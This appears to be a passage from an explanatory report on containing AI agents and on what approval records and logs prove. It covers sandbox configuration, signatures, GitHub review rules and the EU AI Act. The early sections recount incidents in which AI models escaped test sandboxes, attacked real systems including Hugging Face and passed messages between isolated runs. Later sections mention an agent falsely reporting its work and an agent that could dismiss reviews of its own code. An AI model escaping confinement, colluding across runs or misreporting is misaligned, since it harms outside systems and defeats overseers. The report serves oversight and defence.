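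The lack of a network connection was supposed to be the boundary, but the connection existed, so Claude didn't have to break through anything. The sentence in the prompt could no more enforce that boundary than the Replit user's instruction could enforce a freeze on changes. It may even have done harm, because it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It moved its own high-risk tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that can block an escape attempt before the tool call runs. Partners must now verify the configuration before every evaluation and keep the keys for Anthropic's models outside the environment. Prompts must state limits as instructions, such as "You should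 not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.

In a later investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. It also withdrew its confident July claim that Claude attacked real systems because it took them for part of the simulation. It now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it.

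In one experiment, Anthropic replayed parts of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This weakens the reassuring view that the incidents were mainly a mistake about network settings. It also strengthens the case for confinement, since a working network block doesn't depend on what the model believes. Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which is very plausible because the models used an open path. METR, an independent AI evaluation organization, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

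### The service inside OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests in isolated containers with no direct internet access. Some tasks needed extra software, so the containers could reach an internal package service that could fetch packages from the internet. The company assumed that agents could use this service only to get packages.

That assumption had already failed by late May 2026, when agents reached the internet through the service. In July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get online again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the tests hadn't revealed these flaws.

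The boundary between runs also failed. OpenAI meant to keep most training and test runs separate, but from mid-May, agents in different runs exchanged messages through the package service. At first, they didn't need to exploit a security flaw, because OpenAI had given many runs the same credential for the service. OpenAI removed that credential from new runs in early July, but agents soon found another way to leave messages.

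An internal OpenAI team had already seen instances of forbidden internet access in late May. In late June, a monitoring alert led staff to a test that was misusing the package service, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After an outage on 4 July, the company repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

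METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, also examined the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The public account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own report.

OpenAI first removed the package service from the test environment. It is now rebuilding the environment so that high-risk code runs in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster. It also prevents these workloads from reaching the internet indirectly or changing their own network limits. These changes are meant to ensure that a flaw in one service or control no longer lets code reach outside the environment.

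Neither disclosure shows how often an office assistant would escape from a sandbox, because the models were unusually capable, the companies had turned off some of their normal safeguards, and the tasks required the models to attack computer systems. However, any office could have a forgotten open connection, and using one takes no special skill.

The firm can check for this before it lets the assistant run code. Codex includes a command that runs any other command under its sandbox, so the firm can use it to try to open the payroll folder, contact an outside website and connect to the bank. All three should fail, and the firm should repeat the tests whenever it changes the configuration. A similar check would have revealed Anthropic's open connection in minutes. It wouldn't have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service, so the firm should also list every service the assistant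 can reach and what each service can reach.

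## Sign-off records and what they prove

A firm that tests its sandbox and enforces every limit will still make some wrong payments. When it finds one, it has to work out who released the payment and what that person had agreed to. A sign-off record is evidence of both, but it can't stop a payment unless the server checks for the record before paying.

### What a record should contain

Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had rules for electronic sign-offs on records that its regulations require, such as a drug maker's production records. Under eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), a signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, for example review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

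A sign-off record can easily leave out what the sign-off means. The clerk's "OK" on invoice 118 could mean that the clerk compared the amount with the invoice, agreed to the payment, or just saw the message. In BioPharm International's *Signatures*, a company describes an auditor's complaint about its documents, which often listed up to ten reviewers by name and title but didn't define what each was responsible for reviewing. Each reviewer on such a list can assume that someone else checked the numbers.

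The FDA's rules also require a link between the signature and its record, so that nobody can move the signature to another record "by ordinary means", but they don't specify a technique. For a payment, the approval can include the digest of the intent, which ties the approval to one supplier and one amount. The firm also has to keep the intent itself, because nobody can read the amount from the digest.

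Each signature must belong to one person, and the organization has to verify that person's identity before assigning it. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week test of AI agents, in which someone changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner and opened a private channel. The agent took them for the owner and reassigned administrative access. A record that copied the display name would have listed the owner as the person responsible.

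Another rule requires people who sign many records in one sitting to enter every part of their identification, such as a user ID and a password, for the first signature and at least one part for each later one, unless they use biometrics. Under this rule, a finance manager couldn't release twenty payments just by clicking, but she could still type her password for each one without reading what she was approving.

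A payment record should also include the approver's role at the time of approval, because spending limits change. It should also show what happened after the approval. UT Austin puts the outcome in an *effect receipt*. Before the action, the system stores digests of the intent and of the facts behind it, the predicted effects, and a plan to reverse or compensate for them. At execution, it adds the approver, the nonce, the rechecked preconditions and the tool's access. Afterwards, it adds the outside system's identifiers, the observed effects and any notifications.

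### The record for invoice 118

For the 480-euro payment, the server could write two entries:

```
{
  "entry": 5071,
  "type": "approval",
  "decision": "approved",
  "meaning": "compared with the invoice and released",
  "approver": "clerk-14",
  "role": "accounts clerk, limit 500 EUR",
  "requested_by": "accounts assistant, for clerk-14",
  "intent_sha256": "7c1e...",
  "page_sha256": "e40b...",
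  "page_shown_at": "2026-10-05T09:12:31Z",
  "decided_at": "2026-10-05T09:12:35Z"
}

{
  "entry": 5072,
  "type": "receipt",
  "for_approval": 5071,
  "predicted": "480.00 EUR to account A",
  "bank_reference": "B-5521",
  "observed": "480.00 EUR to account A",
  "observed_at": "2026-10-06T07:00:00Z"
}
```

The receipt is a separate entry because the bank's confirmation arrives after the approval is signed, and adding it to the approval would invalidate the signature. The FDA's rules similarly require a time-stamped audit trail in which changes don't obscure earlier information.

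| Auditor's question | What the two entries support |
|---|---|
| Did the clerk's account approve this payment? | Yes, if nobody has altered the record |
| Did the approval cover 480 euros to this supplier? | Yes, if the stored intent matches the digest |
| Could the clerk release that sum? | Yes, if the firm's policy from that day confirms the limit |
| Did the clerk press the button in person? | Unknown; someone else may have used the open session |
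| Did the clerk compare the payment with the invoice? | Doubtful, because the page was open for four seconds |
| Was the invoice genuine? | Unknown |
| Did the money leave for account A? | Yes, if the server got this from the bank |

Four seconds is hardly long enough to open an invoice and compare it, so the times cast doubt on the stated meaning of the approval. A longer gap wouldn't prove that the clerk read anything, since the clerk may have been doing something else. Times are therefore more useful for detecting careless reviews than for showing that a review was careful.

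An auditor should also start from the bank statement and look for the approval for each payment, because someone who reads only the approval log will never find a payment that has no entry there. If a payment has no entry, either the logging failed or something paid the supplier without passing the server's checks.

### Who could have produced the record

Suppose the clerk denies having approved the payment. The value of the record then depends on who else could have made it.

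The weakest evidence is an unsigned flag, such as `approved: true` in the saved state of a run. Anyone who can write to that state can set the flag. The runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited store approvals this way, so none of them keeps a record that an outsider could verify. The flag is enough to resume a paused run on a server that nobody has tampered with, but it proves very little in a dispute.

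An HMAC lets the firm detect a clerk's edits to a log entry, because the clerk doesn't have the key. But it doesn't protect the clerk against the firm, whose own server could have made the entry. If the firm presents the entry as proof, the clerk can correctly point this out.

A public-key signature removes that doubt only if the firm doesn't hold the private key. Some systems might sign for the user with a key stored on the server. An outsider can verify such a signature, but it shows only that the server signed the record. If the private key never leaves the clerk's phone, the server can't sign for the clerk.

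| Evidence | Who could have produced it |
|---|---|
| Unsigned flag | Anyone who can write to the saved state |
| HMAC | Anyone with the shared key, including the firm's server |
| Public-key signature with the server's key | The server, or whoever controls it |
| Public-key signature with a key on the clerk's phone | Whoever can unlock the key on that phone |

The auditor also has to know that the public key belonged to the clerk. An administrator who can register a new key under the clerk's name can sign as the clerk, so the firm needs a trustworthy record of who registered each key and when.

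Even the strongest signature shows only that someone used a key. Kodathala and colleagues distinguish the claim that a person's device signed a particular digest, which a third party can verify, from the claim that the person saw the action. The second claim also depends on the approval page showing the action accurately. No signature can show that the person understood the action. The clerk could read an accurate page on a phone and sign for account A without realizing that the account belongs to a fraudster.

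Signatures on single entries also don't reveal a missing entry. To make deletions visible, a system can use a secret key *K* to compute a value *L* for each entry *m* from the entry itself and the previous value:

```
L_i = HMAC(K; L_(i-1), m_i)
```

If someone removes entry 5071, the value stored with entry 5072 no longer matches. Kodathala and colleagues use a similar, keyed chain in their gateway's audit log, so nobody without the key can rewrite it. Someone with the key could still rebuild the chain, and anyone who can delete entries could remove the most recent ones without breaking the chain. The firm could guard against both by sending the latest value to its outside accountant every evening.

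### Checking the receipt against the bank

The assistant's statement that "invoice 118 has been paid" is model output and can be wrong, as the Replit agent's claim about the lost data was. UT Austin's rule for receipts is that "the agent's own report is not evidence".

The payment tool's result is better evidence than the assistant's summary, but a result of "accepted" may mean only that the bank received the order. The accounts server should therefore look up reference B-5521 at the bank later, with a read-only credential that the assistant can't use. If the assistant did the lookup and reported the answer, the firm would again be relying on the assistant's account of its own work.

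The server can also miss side effects if it looks up only the approved payment. In the earlier example, the accounting software paid two more invoices whenever anyone paid one. A search for B-5521 would return a single correct payment of 480 euros. To find the other two, the server has to compare all of that day's payments to the supplier with the predicted effects. By then the money has gone, but the firm can ask the supplier for a credit and turn off the setting before the next payment.

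### How GitHub turns a review into a gate

Software teams have long used sign-offs that a machine enforces. On GitHub, a developer proposes changes in a pull request, and colleagues can review them before someone merges them into the main version of the code. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a project can require a pull request for every change without requiring that anyone approve it. In that case, an approving review records the reviewer's opinion but isn't needed to merge the code.

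If the project also requires reviews, GitHub blocks the merge until enough people with write access have approved. Reviewers approve with the same click whether or not reviews are required. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes several optional settings that determine how much the approval covers.

| Setting | Effect on an approving review |
|---|---|
| Reviews not required | None; the merge can go ahead without it |
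| Reviews required | The merge waits for the required number of approvals |
| Dismiss stale approvals | A later change to the reviewed differences cancels the approval |
| Require approval of the latest push | Somebody other than the last contributor must approve, but older approvals stand |
| Do not allow bypassing | The rules also apply to administrators, who are otherwise exempt |

When set to dismiss stale approvals, GitHub stores the exact set of changes that the reviewer approved and compares it with the current set. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* explains that without this setting, a developer can get approval for one version and merge another. Requiring approval of the latest push is less disruptive for large pull requests with many reviewers, but GitHub considers dismissal safer for teams worried about someone adding unapproved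 code to an approved pull request.

GitHub has also had to tighten its rules for approvals. *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that an approval would count only towards the pull request it was given for. The FDA's rule against transferring a signature to another record addresses the same concern. GitHub also began to dismiss approvals as stale when a change in the surrounding code altered the starting point for the comparison.

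A refusal also needs protection, because anyone with write permission can normally dismiss a blocking review if the reviewer who asked for changes isn't available. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) announced a setting that limits this to chosen people, teams and apps. Without such a limit, a coding agent with write permission might be able to dismiss an objection to its own work.

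The automated checks that run alongside reviews have a similar weakness. Anyone with write permission can set a check's status, unless the project accepts it only from a named app. A skipped check also counts as passing, so a successful merge doesn't prove that the tests ran.

To interpret an old approval, an auditor needs the project's settings from the day of the merge, including the list of people who could bypass them. If an agent pushes code from its own account, the team should also find out whether the developer who directed the agent can count as the "other person" who must approve the code.

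### What Codex logs

Ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed. They don't show why the agent acted or what the user wanted, as OpenAI explains in its account of how its staff use Codex. Codex can export records of the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of Model Context Protocol servers, and connections the network proxy allowed or refused. Business and education customers can also get activity logs through a separate compliance platform.

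OpenAI's sample configuration has a separate setting for including prompts in the record. Without the prompt, an investigator can see that a user approved deleting a folder but not what the user had asked for, so they can't tell whether it was a mistake. But prompts can contain personal or confidential material, so the firm has to restrict who reads them.

OpenAI's security staff use the logs when an alert reports unusual behavior on an employee's computer. An AI agent reads the original request, the actions, the approvals and the network decisions, and helps the staff separate expected behavior and honest mistakes from activity that needs escalation. The agent saves the staff from reading long logs, but OpenAI gives no error rate for it, and its analysis is another model's account of events, so the staff should check serious cases against the logs themselves.

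These logs cover much more of an agent's work than an approval flag does, but they would still have gaps as proof of a payment. A tool result records what the payment tool returned, which may differ from what the bank did. The firm would also need to know whether users can turn off the export of logs that record their own decisions. OpenAI's samples put the export settings in an ordinary configuration file, while the permitted sandbox modes are in a requirements file that users can't override.

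### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), one group of these systems covers uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment, education and critical infrastructure. Another covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. An assistant that pays invoices probably falls outside both groups, but one that screens job applicants probably falls in the first.

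None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the Annex III uses on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that entered into force six days before that date, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will now apply to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500, a system already on the market by the relevant date will come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

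| Article | Subject | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Logs | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Human oversight | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Use | The organization using the system must assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs it controls |

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs that help identify risks and substantial changes to the systems, and monitor how they work in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires two people to verify such a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk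 systems, Article 12 doesn't require the approver's name, so a log could probably comply without showing who approved an action.

Article 14 also addresses *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Providers must enable a system's overseers to stay aware of this tendency and to disregard or override the output. Awareness alone may not help much, since reviewers in the studies often approved harmful actions, but the power to override at least makes oversight possible.

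Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organizations that use AI systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* gives the same minimum for the companies that provide the systems. Other laws may require longer retention. Six months is short for financial records. If logs are deleted after that time, an auditor who examines a year's payments the following spring would find none for the first half of the year. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendments to the Act kept the duty to put competent people in charge of oversight.

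### Deterrence and blame

People who know their name will stay on a decision may take more care with it, and they are less able to deny it later. The FDA's rules in eCFR require organizations to have written policies that hold people responsible for actions under their electronic signatures, "in order to deter record and signature falsification". Records also assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. If the clerk's approval means "compared with the invoice" and the manager's means "within budget", each knows which check they are responsible for.

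The FDA's stated aim is to deter falsification, which is deliberate. The threat of blame may do little to stop a reviewer who is tired or has seen nothing suspicious for weeks from accidentally overlooking a changed account number. It could also make reviewers refuse anything unfamiliar, which protects them but delays legitimate payments. The rule is evidence that regulators expect records to deter fraud, but it does not measure how much they do.

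A record can also lead a firm to blame the wrong person. Suppose a finance manager has 200 payments to release on a Friday afternoon, and late payments count against her. The page shows each supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, and she approves a payment to a fraudster. The log contains her name, the time and a valid signature, so she appears to have caused the loss. The people who left the account number off the page and decided how many payments she should review don't appear in the log. The firm may discipline her and leave the page as it is.

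This is a serious objection to using a sign-off as proof of fault, but it isn't a reason for the firm to keep fewer records. With less evidence, the manager would find it harder to show that she had no real chance to notice the fraud. Keeping a copy of the page and recording how much time she had and how many requests were waiting could protect her. The firm can also require whoever designs the page and whoever sets the workload to sign off on those decisions.

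Whether her signature should count against her depends on whether she could have seen the problem, had the time and knowledge to recognize it, and was free to refuse. If the page had shown that the supplier's account had changed the day before, and she had only three payments to review that morning, it would be fair to ask why she released this one.
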